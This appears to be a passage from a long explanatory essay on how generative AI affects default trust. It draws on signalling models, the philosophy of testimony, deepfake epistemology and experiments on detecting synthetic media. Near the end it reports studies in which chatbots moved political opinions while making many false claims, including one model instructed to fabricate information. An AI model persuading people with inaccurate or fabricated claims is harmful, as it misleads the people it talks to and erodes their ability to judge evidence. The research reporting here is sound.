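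Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained when a signal is informative. Employers can't see ability directly, but a degree can reveal it if getting one is harder for weak students than for able ones. The same reasoning applies to honesty. Let B be what a sender gains if the listener believes the message. The message separates honest from dishonest senders if sending it takes less than B in money and effort for honest senders and more than B for dishonest ones. Honest senders may need to spend nothing, as long as dishonest ones would have to spend more than B. A grandson's voice on the phone used to meet this condition almost perfectly, because he could use it without effort and it was almost impossible for anyone else to imitate.

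Say B is 10, and a detailed, well-informed letter costs an honest sender 3 and a dishonest one 15, so only honest people write. An AI tool then cuts the costs to 2 and 4. Now everyone writes, and the reader can't use the letter to tell who is honest. The reader could demand three such letters, which would cost honest senders 6 and dishonest ones 12. Only honest people would write again, but at twice their original cost. If the tool made the costs equal for both groups, demanding more letters would not separate them.

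*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models a job market in which workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. Employers can still tell who is able, but weaker workers' purchases raise the standard, so the most able may have to work harder than before. But if workers can also sell their output on the side and AI is abundant, the signal stops depending on effort and everyone invests too little in skill. In this model, watermarking AI output can leave workers better or worse off.

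*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models hiring when applicants can also provide evidence that AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. Able applicants distinguish themselves most efficiently by using such trials first and adding polished written work only if the trials aren't enough. Able and weak applicants can look identical only if they have all used up the available trial time. In some cases, however, requiring employers to offer more trials leads the AI company to switch from serving able applicants to serving weak ones, and employers end up knowing less.

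These models are purely theoretical, and they concern ability, not truthfulness. However, *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that written job applications worked as Spence-like signals until AI writing tools disrupted them. The models' lesson for default trust is fairly hopeful. Easy imitation ruins particular signals, but people can often switch to others that are still hard to fake. For example, a grandmother who no longer trusts the voice on the phone can call her grandson's number.

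### Ferrara's paradox and the case for more trust

In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026), Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubts that people and institutions can easily move to better signals. Ferrara argues that courts, banks and newsrooms treated documents, voices and faces as proof because they were expensive to forge, and that AI has made forging them cheap. The published version describes a "market failure" in which the cost of producing convincing evidence falls toward zero and the cost of verifying it rises "toward infinity". Some people will then believe convincing fakes, while others will believe nothing. The paradox is that media realistic enough to fool anyone may lead societies to "rationally" discount digital evidence altogether.

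Ferrara predicts that people will rely more on authenticated channels, that corrections will take longer to spread, that institutions will spend more on verification, and that more people will dismiss real evidence as fake. Researchers could measure all four. But greater reliance on authenticated channels would be a sign that people were adapting, so it can't by itself show that trust had collapsed.

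The argument is stated in words, but in the decision model it amounts to p falling while c rises, which leads a listener to ignore everything. The claim that c rises is the weak part. Spotting a forged invoice by looking at it gets harder as forgeries improve, but phoning the supplier is as easy as before. Ferrara recommends this change, from trusting what looks authentic to trusting what arrives through a secure procedure. Where such procedures stay easy to use, ignoring all digital evidence isn't rational. It could be rational for a newsroom that receives an anonymous video from a war zone and has nobody to call.

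Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where to direct effort. In their simulation, a population's score is the percentage of all news that is reliable and accepted, minus the percentage that is misinformation and accepted. They assume that 5% of news is misinformation, and that people accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation. The acceptance rates come from experiments in which participants judged individual stories (appendix, *Estimation of the acceptance rate of fake news and reliable information*). These assumptions give a score of (0.95 × 60) − (0.05 × 30), or 55.5.

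In Acerbi and colleagues' model, the score would rise by only 1.5 if people stopped believing misinformation entirely, because the model contains so little of it. They report that increasing acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point would have the same effect. By their formula one point adds 0.95, so it would take about 1.6 points, but the conclusion barely changes. They argue that additional effort would do more good building trust in reliable sources, though they don't recommend abandoning the fight against misinformation, which may be part of the reason it is rare.

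This result assumes that believing a false story does as much harm as believing a true one does good (L = G in the decision model). For other shares of misinformation and other levels of harm, the table shows how many percentage points acceptance of reliable news would have to rise to do as much good as ending all belief in misinformation. Acceptance starts at 60%, so it can't rise by more than 40 points.

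| Share of news that is misinformation | Harm equal to benefit | Harm 4 times benefit | Harm 25 times benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 6.3 | 39.5 |
| 25% | 10 | 40 | Impossible |
| 50% | 30 | Impossible | Impossible |

The case for concentrating on trust is strong in the top left of the table and disappears towards the bottom right. Acerbi and colleagues defend equal weights by pointing out that a true story could counter every false one, so believing the true story does as much good as believing the false one does harm. They also cite evidence that most misinformation has little effect. Equal weights are reasonable for a health rumour that a news report can correct, but no true message offsets the loss when a scammer uses a cloned voice to empty someone's savings account.

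The two papers also measure different things. The 5% comes from studies that classified news by its source, mostly in the United States and Europe and before today's AI tools existed. It doesn't cover personal posts, group chats and memes, or the phone calls, invoices and identity documents that worry Ferrara most. Both papers could be right, since news could still be mostly reliable even if most unsolicited calls asking for money are fraudulent.

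Ferrara expects fakes to damage belief in real evidence, and Acerbi and colleagues tested a version of this. In one extension of their simulation, each piece of misinformation a person accepted made them more likely to reject reliable news, and each piece of reliable news they accepted made them more likely to reject misinformation. Even when the harmful effect was about a hundred times as strong as the helpful one, people still accepted reliable news more readily than misinformation. In another extension, accepting misinformation made it more common, but it became prevalent only when the effect was similarly lopsided, which Acerbi and colleagues consider highly unrealistic. However, people in these simulations lost trust only by accepting misinformation, never because of a warning.

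These sources agree more than their conclusions suggest. When trust did fall in the simulation, most of the damage came from people rejecting reliable news, which is the loss Ferrara fears. The practical disagreement is about when to warn people. Suppose a warning cuts acceptance of false stories by 10 points and acceptance of true ones by 1 point. If 5% of stories are false, the warning adds 0.5 to the score and subtracts 0.95, so it does more harm than good. If 25% are false, it adds 2.5 and subtracts 0.75.

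## Philosophical arguments about justified belief among persuasive fakes

The decision model shows when it is in someone's interest to believe a message, but not whether the belief is justified. Suppose the grandson really is in jail and the voice on the phone is his, but scammers with cloned voices have called ten other houses on the street that week. His grandmother believes him. Many philosophers would still deny that she knows he is in jail, because she would have believed a clone just as readily. If they are right, fakes can do harm that no count of frauds would include, because people could go on believing true things but lose their right to be sure of them.

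### When a listener may believe what people say

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything one person tells another as true, not only statements made in court. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), thought that people are justified in believing testimony only because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. On this view, a report is evidence in the way that smoke is evidence of fire. C. A. J. Coady objected in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody has checked more than a small fraction of what others have told them, and that most checks rely on more testimony, such as a clerk's record of a birth date on a birth certificate.

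Elizabeth Fricker's *Against Gullibility* (1994) requires less of listeners than Hume did. They don't have to show that testimony in general is reliable, but they do need grounds for thinking that the particular speaker is sincere and knows the subject. Fricker expected them to get those grounds by monitoring the speaker for signs of insincerity or ignorance, mostly without noticing. Kourken Michaelian pointed out in 2010 that the lie-detection experiments pose a problem for this view, since people who monitor a speaker's manner do little better than chance. The requirement is easier to meet if listeners also weigh motives, track record and content, as Sperber and Mercier think they do.

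Thomas Reid, who wrote soon after Hume, thought that people have two matching natural tendencies, to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that children could learn nothing without the second. Tyler Burge defended a modern version in *Content Preservation* (1993), arguing that a person may accept any intelligible statement that someone presents as true unless there is a stronger reason not to. Coady argued that testimony could not be mostly false, because nobody could learn what words mean in a community where reports rarely matched the facts.

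Coady's argument doesn't justify trust in any particular channel, because language would survive even if every unexpected call about bail money were a lie. AI poses a bigger problem for Burge's argument, which treats an intelligible message as a sign of a rational mind, and a rational mind as a likely source of truth. A language model can write an intelligible case for whatever conclusion its user requests. In an article summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Generative AI, Quadruple Deception & Trust* (2025), the philosopher Judith Simon describes four kinds of deception that lead people to misplace both trust and distrust, including deception about what they are dealing with.

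Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, describes two ways a listener can lose a default justification, by getting evidence that the claim is false or evidence that the speaker is unreliable. Philosophers call the second undercutting defeat. In John Pollock's standard example, someone sees a wall that looks red, then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The wall may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a reason to think so.

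The two camps agree more as people learn about fakes. Before anyone had heard of voice cloning, Reid would have said the grandmother was justified in believing the caller without further evidence, and Hume would have said she was justified because her grandson's calls had always been genuine. Once she has read the FTC's alert, she has a reason to doubt an unexpected call for money, and Burge's default no longer applies. She now needs a positive reason to believe the caller, such as a successful callback, which Hume's view would require anyway. The camps still disagree about people who have heard no warning. If fakes are already common, a defender of default justification can say that such people are justified but unlucky, while a follower of Hume must decide whether an out-of-date track record still counts.

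Neither camp gives a figure for how common fakes must be before default trust stops being justified. One fake in a million calls is surely too few. Some philosophers think a belief needs more justification when more is at stake, which would fit the decision model.

### Recordings that carry less information

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2021), Northeastern University philosopher Don Fallis made the simplest argument about fakes. He uses Brian Skyrms's account of signals, in which a signal carries information by changing how probable something is.

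1. A recording is evidence of an event to the extent that such a recording is more likely to exist if the event happened than if it didn't.
2. Cheap deepfakes make it more likely that convincing recordings exist of events that never happened.
3. So convincing recordings, including genuine ones, carry less information than they used to.

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a minister took a bribe. If the minister took it, there is a 50% chance that a convincing video of it would turn up. If not, the chance used to be 0.1%, because faking such a video took a film studio. Seeing the video would have raised the viewer's estimate from 10% to 98%. If cheap tools raise the chance of a convincing fake to 5%, the same video raises the estimate only to 53%. If a fake is as likely to turn up as a genuine video, the estimate stays at 10%. Videos would then be, as Fallis put it in Axios'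 *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing".

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, so critics question the probabilities. Sorell (2022) argues in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that deepfake technology is not especially well suited to producing believable political misinformation. Keith Raymond Harris has pointed out since 2021 that people rarely judge a video without knowing where it came from. In *Real Fakes*, Harris argues that fakes threaten only the knowledge we get from content that resembles them in relevant ways. Many fakes from anonymous accounts make the next anonymous clip less trustworthy, but have little effect on the trustworthiness of footage from a broadcaster that checks its material. In the bribery example, the chance of a convincing fake might be 5% for an anonymous account and still 0.1% for the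 broadcaster, so an average of the two would mislead viewers about both.

This is a good reply for anyone with access to well-run sources. It helps less with a bystander's video of a police shooting, which matters because no institution was there to film it. Fakes can also imitate the source, for example by copying a broadcaster's logo or cloning a relative's voice.

Some philosophers think that even rare fakes can destroy knowledge. Their usual example is a driver who looks at a real barn, unaware that the district is full of barn fronts with nothing behind them. The driver's belief is true, but could easily have been false. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* applies the example to genuine videos in a feed that also contains deepfakes. It considers Duncan Pritchard's theory that knowledge requires a belief that couldn't easily have been wrong. Pritchard can't escape the problem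 by saying that fakes are improbable, because the theory is meant to explain why someone with a one-in-a-million lottery ticket doesn't know that it has lost, and its explanation is that a win, though improbable, could easily have happened.

On that view, viewers start to lose knowledge while fakes are still uncommon, if a fake could easily have been next in the feed. But many people, including some philosophers, think the driver does know there is a barn. And a viewer who has lost knowledge only in this strict sense can still be 98% sure, which is enough for most decisions.

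### Recordings as a check on liars

Rini argues that the chance of being recorded gives people more reason to be sincere and competent when they speak. People usually try to be both because a reputation as a liar or an idiot would harm them, and they are more likely to get one if they lie or blunder when somebody might be recording. Rini therefore calls recordings an "epistemic backstop".

1. It is reasonable to rely on strangers' testimony partly because strangers have an incentive to speak truthfully and carefully.
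2. Recordings provide some of that incentive, because they can expose false testimony.
3. They can do this because they are independent of testimony. A viewer sees what happened and doesn't have to take the camera operator's word for it.
4. Once people know that recordings can be faked, and that liars can dismiss genuine ones, a recording is only as good as the reputation of whoever made it.
5. The incentive then weakens, and relying on strangers becomes less reasonable.

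In some of Rini's examples, a recording corrects a particular lie. Richard Nixon's aides vouched for him for months until a tape revealed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the Watergate inquiry, and even his closest defenders turned on him. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior Japanese finance official, denied harassing a reporter who turned out to have recorded him. He said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his because he heard his own voice only "through my own body", and soon had to resign. Rini thinks it matters more that the mere possibility of being recorded keeps people honest. When Donald Trump hinted in 2017 that he had tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired, many observers became more inclined to believe Comey, who must have known that a president might be recording him.

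The independence of recordings is the philosophically difficult step. Rini illustrates it with a painting of a Greek temple in Sicily that didn't match her memory of the place. A photograph showed that the painter had moved things around to improve the composition. A painting depends on the painter's honesty and skill, just as a statement depends on the speaker's, but a photograph can show things the photographer never noticed.

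Rini expects the check that recordings place on speakers to weaken through "backstop crises", public disputes in which a politician calls a damaging recording fake and nobody can settle the question. Who wins matters little, because everyone learns that a recording can be contested. This resembles the liar's dividend, but the harm spreads further. If speakers no longer fear recordings, more of them will lie, so AI could raise the share of people's statements that are false even if it writes none of them. The argument covers only testimony about public events, since most people don't expect to be recorded at home. Rini calls her claims about the consequences speculative.

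Habgood-Coote (2023) argues in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* that recordings have always depended on trust. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, calibrated and maintained it, even without knowing who they are. Similarly, someone who believes a news photograph relies on a community that enforces rules about images. The philosopher Dominic Lopes made a similar point about digital photography in 2016. People continued to trust news photographs even after pictures became easy to alter, because altering them "is unprofessional, and is punished". On this account, deepfakes break the same rules that misleading edits and false captions already broke. They make videos somewhat less reliable, but videos remain the same kind of evidence. Habgood-Coote adds that a check on testimony may not need to be independent of it, because people can also compare what different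 witnesses say.

History supports much of this. Photographers in the 1840s and 1850s pasted skies from one negative into landscapes from another. In 1869, after the trial of a man who sold photographs of ghosts, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1871 Eugène Appert hired actors to pose as members of the Paris Commune committing atrocities, pasted the real members' heads onto the actors' bodies, and sold the results as documentary photographs. Film-makers used toy boats to stage naval battles of the Spanish-American War of 1898.

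Newspaper photography became more trustworthy when the profession changed its rules. By the late 1890s, journalists had turned "fake" from a neutral word for a technique into an insult, and photographers who wanted the public's trust began using it against colleagues who altered pictures. The change was slow, and the *New York Evening Graphic* was still printing staged composites in the 1920s.

Rini had anticipated the objection that trust survived Photoshop, and replied that video is more compelling than still images and that deepfake tools make it easy for forgers to answer doubts. If someone doubts a recording and asks for another from a different angle, a forger can now produce one, which was rarely possible before.

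Habgood-Coote's history shows that trust in recordings can recover, but the recovery took decades and relied on newspapers that could fire a photographer, which nobody can do to an anonymous account. Habgood-Coote also called most deepfakes "superbly janky" and stressed how much skill and material a good one takes. That argument has held up poorly. The same month the paper appeared, the FTC warned that scammers could clone a voice from a short clip.

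A weaker form of Rini's argument holds even if recordings always depended on trust. A recording can deter lying as long as liars expect others to believe it. Suppose that a politician gains 10 from a lie and loses 100 if a recording exposes it, and that the chance of such a recording is 20%. The expected loss is 20, so the politician is better off being honest. If calling the recording fake would save the politician six times out of ten, the expected loss falls to 8, and the politician is better off lying. A moderate fall in the credibility of recordings could therefore cause a large rise in lying among people whose expected loss from lying is only slightly more than their gain.

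### Persuasive arguments for every conclusion

In *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026), Cambridge philosopher Ari Deller extends the worry about recordings to reasoning, arguing that widespread AI-generated arguments will undermine people's justification for beliefs they reach through argument. McKenna's *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power* (2026) sets out the reasoning, in which an argument is "infelicitous" if its conclusion is false or its reasons don't support that conclusion.

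1. Developers can train AI to persuade more easily than to be truthful, because people can tell when an argument has persuaded them but often can't tell whether its conclusion is true.
2. AI will therefore become very good at producing persuasive arguments for any conclusion, including false ones.
3. A large share of the persuasive arguments that people meet will then be infelicitous.
4. When that happens, the persuasiveness of an argument is no longer a good sign that it is sound.
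5. People who believe something because an argument persuaded them therefore have an undercutting defeater, and lack knowledge even if the conclusion is true.

Deller compares this to the diamond trade. Jewellers used to identify diamonds by how well they conduct heat. In the 1990s manufacturers began mass-producing moissanite, which passes the same test. A jeweller holding a real diamond could no longer rely on a positive result, although nothing about the diamond had changed. Deller's point depends on a large share of arguments actually being misleading, unlike the old sceptical worry that any argument might be.

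The claim that persuasiveness will stop indicating truth is uncertain. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that an instruction to use only accurate information greatly reduced a model's ability to spread conspiracy beliefs, so accuracy does limit what a model can persuade people to believe. But a propagandist has no reason to give that instruction. People may also be too vigilant to be persuaded as easily as Deller expects. Deller replies that vigilance either fails to stop bad arguments or becomes so extreme that people reject good ones too, and that people know less either way. This reply omits the intermediate case that Sperber and Mercier describe, in which people reject bad arguments more often than good ones.

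McKenna accepts the conclusion but thinks it doesn't depend on AI being super-persuasive. Moissanite ruined the heat test because it was plentiful, and it only had to be good enough to pass. Likewise, if AI argues about as well as a skilled person but at almost no cost, people will face more arguments for incompatible conclusions than anyone can examine. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* reports that AI's advantage over expert persuaders came from presenting more information faster, which fits this view. McKenna adds that intellectuals have always produced persuasive arguments for incompatible conclusions, and most people don't think this destroys knowledge. The difference is probably that people produce arguments much more slowly than AI does.

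Adding more arguments doesn't by itself raise the share with false conclusions, however. If people have written 100 arguments on each side of a yes-or-no question, half of the 200 have a false conclusion. If AI adds a million to each side, the share is still half. But the share that anyone has tested falls, because critics could answer the 200 and make the refutations widely known, but they can't answer two million. McKenna's version therefore depends on human scrutiny failing to keep up, and it would be much weaker if people could automate reliable scrutiny as easily as AI automates argument.

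Harris's point about similar content also implies that the damage is limited. A reader who can follow every step of a short proof doesn't rely on its persuasiveness, so the number of bad proofs elsewhere makes no difference. The defeater applies where readers can't check the facts or the reasoning, for instance when an argument for lower taxes rests on growth figures they have never seen. Even then, a reader may know that a particular source gets its figures right. But most people can't check much of what they read about politics, medicine and economics, so the damage could still be widespread.

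### Refusing to be persuaded

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about long-term risks from AI, imagined a system that takes any conclusion and any audience and returns the most convincing arguments for that audience. Anyone who joined a discussion would then risk someone hijacking their values. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, took up this idea and a related suggestion that taking arguments at face value in such a world is a security vulnerability. People might sensibly ignore arguments and ask only whether the speaker seems to be on their side. Kokotajlo thought the extreme version unlikely, and expected persuasion tools to improve gradually while defences improved too. But he thought even a modest decline in collective reasoning would matter, because societies need such reasoning to solve every other problem.

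The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had described a mild version of this defence, with no AI involved, in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). He had found the books of Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, convincing. He then found the rebuttals convincing, and the replies to the rebuttals too. He concluded that his feeling of being convinced was no guide to the truth in ancient history, and that he should stay with the mainstream view however good the next argument sounded.

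This can be rational. Suppose that 5% of the surprising claims a reader meets in some field are true, and that the reader finds the argument convincing for 80% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones. Finding an argument convincing should then raise the reader's confidence only from 5% to about 6%. For a specialist who finds the same argument convincing, but who is usually convinced by 80% of the true claims and only 5% of the false ones, confidence should rise from 5% to about 46%. This is Fallis's calculation, applied to the reader's own judgement instead of a video.

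A reader who ignores persuasive arguments misses any true beliefs they would have led to, and loses most when the accepted view is wrong. In the 1850s, a doctor who ignored clever arguments against established medicine would have avoided a good deal of quackery, but would also have ignored Ignaz Semmelweis's case for washing hands. Alexander acknowledged this loss and was glad that some people remain open to strange arguments, because they find out when something basic is wrong. A society can function with many people deferring to specialists, as long as the specialists still examine the arguments.

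Refusal also protects whatever a person already believes. Someone who has accepted a false claim about vaccines and then stops listening to arguments will keep believing it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) considers the possibility that people lock in their views this way, but also that abundant persuasive arguments make them humbler or that valid arguments win out. It also notes that people may come to treat AI systems as colleagues or romantic partners and defer to them. If so, judging speakers by whether they seem friendly is a poor defence, since AI can seem friendly too.

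Readers rarely have to choose between accepting an argument and ignoring it. They can treat a convincing argument as a reason to look further, by asking a specialist, waiting for replies, or, if a chatbot wrote it, having the same chatbot argue the other side. Ignoring such arguments altogether makes most sense when readers judge them poorly, can't check them quickly, and would lose a lot by being wrong.

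### Who supplies the arguments

The flood McKenna describes comes from all sides, but in the slightly earlier *Sophistry on Steroids*, McKenna worries more about one that a few companies control. That paper compares AI to the sophists of ancient Greece, teachers of rhetoric whom later writers accused of arguing for any conclusion a client would pay for. On this account, it is not irrational to change one's mind after weighing a chatbot's arguments on tax. But if most of the arguments in circulation are machine-made and only a handful of firms can afford to build the machines, those firms can shape which arguments the public hears, even if they mean well. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) had given a similar warning that human beliefs might come to depend on the small group of people who run persuasive systems.

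Building a leading model is expensive, but even a small campaign group can ask an existing one for a thousand arguments. The companies' power therefore lies mostly in which positions their models will produce arguments for, and how good those arguments are, when millions of people ask. Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side of a question, and a popular chatbot usually offers nine from one side and two from the other. A careful reader could check all eleven, find every one sound, and still come away with the wrong idea of which side has the better case. To avoid this, the reader would have to notice that arguments were missing, and nothing in the conversation would make them suspicious.

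If people did notice, distrust could spread to honest uses. McKenna imagines a health authority that uses AI to persuade people to take a new vaccine. Those who already doubt the vaccine would see their opponents using a powerful tool, and the more often this happened, the more suspicious people would become of AI itself.

Deller recommends rules on AI products and research on truthful systems. McKenna doubts that such rules can solve a problem of market domination. That seems too pessimistic, since competition law exists to deal with dominant firms. Competition could make the supply of arguments more balanced, but it would not reduce the number that people have to examine.

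## Experiments on spotting synthetic content and resisting AI persuasion

Deller and McKenna assume that AI can produce convincing material at almost no cost. Some experimenters have tested this by mixing real and synthetic items and asking people which is which. Others have had people talk to a chatbot, usually about politics, and measured how much their opinions changed.

Recognising synthetic content is a different task from recognising a lie. A man who has lost his speech to illness can use a clone of his own voice to tell his grandmother, truthfully, that he is in hospital. A scammer can lie in his own voice, and anyone can post genuine footage of an old riot as if it were new. Someone who spotted and distrusted all synthetic content, but believed everything else, would wrongly doubt the sick man and still believe the scammer and the riot post. Spotting synthetic content protects people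 only when the synthetic part is itself the deception, as when a stranger calls in a grandson's voice.

Most of these experiments also tell participants to look for fakes, so they show how well people do when they are already on guard.

### Faces, voices and video

In 2024 Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) reports that people in these studies classified 55.5% of items correctly overall and 62% of audio clips, the easiest kind. The overall figure is close to the 54% average accuracy for detecting lies. In *As Good As A Coin Toss*, 1,276 people were tested on images, audio and video, and their accuracy was also near 50%.

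Still pictures of faces are especially hard to judge. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) identified nine studies of photorealistic fake faces, and in many of them untrained people scored near chance. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), participants only narrowly beat chance on portraits, and repeated sessions helped little. Participants did somewhat better in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026), in which Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues asked 172 young adults to classify 40 faces and 40 voices. They scored significantly above chance on both, but the researchers found no evidence that people who were good at faces were also good at voices, and participants' confidence predicted their accuracy only for faces.

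The most useful study of voices is *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024). The team cloned the voices of 220 people from two short recordings each, using a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. In one experiment, 304 listeners who had not been told that some voices were clones heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was that speaker's clone, they answered "same person" about 80% of the time. By comparison, the typical listener gave that answer for only 11% of pairs in which two different people had similar voices. In the other experiment, 300 listeners judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones.

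The first experiment is closer to the grandmother's position, because she has no particular reason to think about AI when the phone rings. But she knows her grandson's voice, and these listeners had never heard the speakers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that people who know a voice well may be harder to fool. There is little evidence on this, and some of it is discouraging. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes a study in which people correctly identified a clone of a professor they knew just 37% of the time, compared with 60% to 80% in many studies of voice clones. However, a professor's voice is probably less familiar than a grandson's. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that most voice studies use short clips with no context. A real scam call comes with a frightening story and a deadline.

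### What newer generators have changed

*DF26* (2026) gives the clearest answer for video because it tested people on both its own new deepfakes and two comparable existing collections. Viewers recognised real clips about equally well in all three (73% to 76%), but they caught only 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of those in the existing collections. The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", overstates the result, since viewers called 53% of the new fakes fake but only 24% of the real clips. Their ability to tell the two apart, measured by d′, was still much lower on the new collection, at about 0.8, compared with 1.3 and 1.1 on the others.

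How well people spot AI-generated video depends heavily on the type of generator. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips, all silent, with unlimited replays. The viewers caught 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from a written description. They accepted 64% of the real clips. *Synthetic Realities* reports a general bias towards assuming that clips are synthetic, but its averages imply that viewers answered "real" slightly more than half the time, though they called 52% of the real nature footage AI-generated. Veo 3 dates from 2025, so its successors probably fool more people.

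Müller and Choong ran a public online game in which 1,768 players judged 35,532 voice clips, about half of them real and the rest generated by 138 voice systems. Players correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the real voices. In a 2021 version of the game, both figures were about 73%. Müller and Choong conclude that people detect fakes as well as before but have become more sceptical of real speech.

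Players' sensitivity fell from a d′ of about 1.2 to 0.9, while their response bias moved only a little towards "fake" (c went from about 0 to 0.1). The fakes had become harder to distinguish from real voices, so players kept catching the same share of fakes only by rejecting more real voices. The game told players the right answer after every clip, which may have taught them to answer "fake" more often. Two of the three collections of real recordings are also newer than the 2021 game, so the clips themselves may account for some of the change. Although the average detection rate was stable, it varied between systems. Players caught only 61.3% of clips from commercial services, which are the easiest for a scammer to use, against more than 75% from some older designs.

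The viewers in DF26 and the players in the voice game both became worse at telling real from fake, but the viewers missed more fakes, while the players doubted more real recordings. Better fakes cause people to make more mistakes, and how suspicious people are determines whether they mostly miss fakes or doubt real content.

Results vary widely across other recent video studies. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants were right about 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes, and equally confident about both. The 36 observers in *Real or Synthetic?* (2026) reliably picked out the synthetic clip when they had a real one to compare it with, which someone scrolling through a feed rarely has. But when *SynthForensics* (2026) paired new synthetic videos with real footage, participants judged the synthetic one more realistic only 24% of the time, yet flagged it as fake only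 40%. They may have sensed a difference without being willing to call anything fake, though these figures come from only ten pairs.

The table puts the main results beside Bond and DePaulo's averages for lies. The d′ values are rough because they come from group averages.

| What people judged | Real or true items rejected | Fake or false items accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake videos (*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*) | 21% | 28% | 1.4 |
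| Synthetic voices (Müller and Choong) | 36% | 29% | 0.9 |
| New deepfake videos (*DF26*) | 24% | 47% | 0.8 |
| Cloned voices (Barrington and colleagues) | 33% | 39% | 0.7 |
| Clips from written descriptions (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 36% | 57% | 0.2 |
| Lies (Bond and DePaulo) | 39% | 53% | 0.2 |

People are usually better at spotting synthetic content than at spotting lies, but against a good generator they can be just as bad. Even the better scores help little in practice when fakes are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 calls that appeared to come from relatives used a cloned voice, and people judged them as accurately as Barrington's listeners did, they would catch 6 of the clones and doubt 323 genuine calls.

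### Text, and help from software

Text offers people the fewest clues that it is synthetic. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a large study across several countries in which people often scored at or below chance on images, audio and text. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan add in *Can AI persuade us?* that people struggle to recognise AI-written product reviews and phishing messages, and that familiarity with AI doesn't consistently help. This is partly because people look for the wrong signs. According to *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), they tend to take grammatical errors as a sign of AI, although careless human writers make far more of them. This agrees with the earlier experiments in which more than 4,600 people could not identify AI-written self-descriptions.

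How well detection software works depends on the material. *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a study in which programs were up to 97% accurate on pictures of faces, where the human participants did poorly, but people did better than the programs on video. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors. On face-swapped videos that volunteers had filmed at home, people were right 78% of the time and the average detector 54%. Combining the ratings of about six people per video raised human accuracy to 93%, so a newsroom might benefit from asking several colleagues to judge a clip before trusting it.

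These were mostly face swaps that ordinary users could make with public tools, and the best fakes are harder to spot. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reported in July that deepfakes were evading tools Farid had built, and that he no longer trusted his own eyes. Ferrara's claim that verification is getting more expensive seems right, at least for anyone who verifies by inspecting the file.

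### How far a chatbot can move opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest persuasion experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model arguing for a set position, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

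The conditions moved opinions by 9.4 points on average. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can".

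This kind of persuasion doesn't require an expensive model. The team paired an open model small enough to run on a laptop with a second model that chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The team used an AI fact-checker, which they had tested against professionals, to rate 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. When a later version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and got 30% of them wrong. That is six or seven false claims, compared with about one in the average conversation.

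However, the models' false claims did not make them persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but moved opinions no further. Models seem to persuade by making many claims, and to make more mistakes as they add more. This is mildly reassuring about propaganda, since fabrication didn't help the model persuade people. But it didn't hurt either, so participants' vigilance can't have done much to filter the claims.

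### AI against debaters and fundraisers
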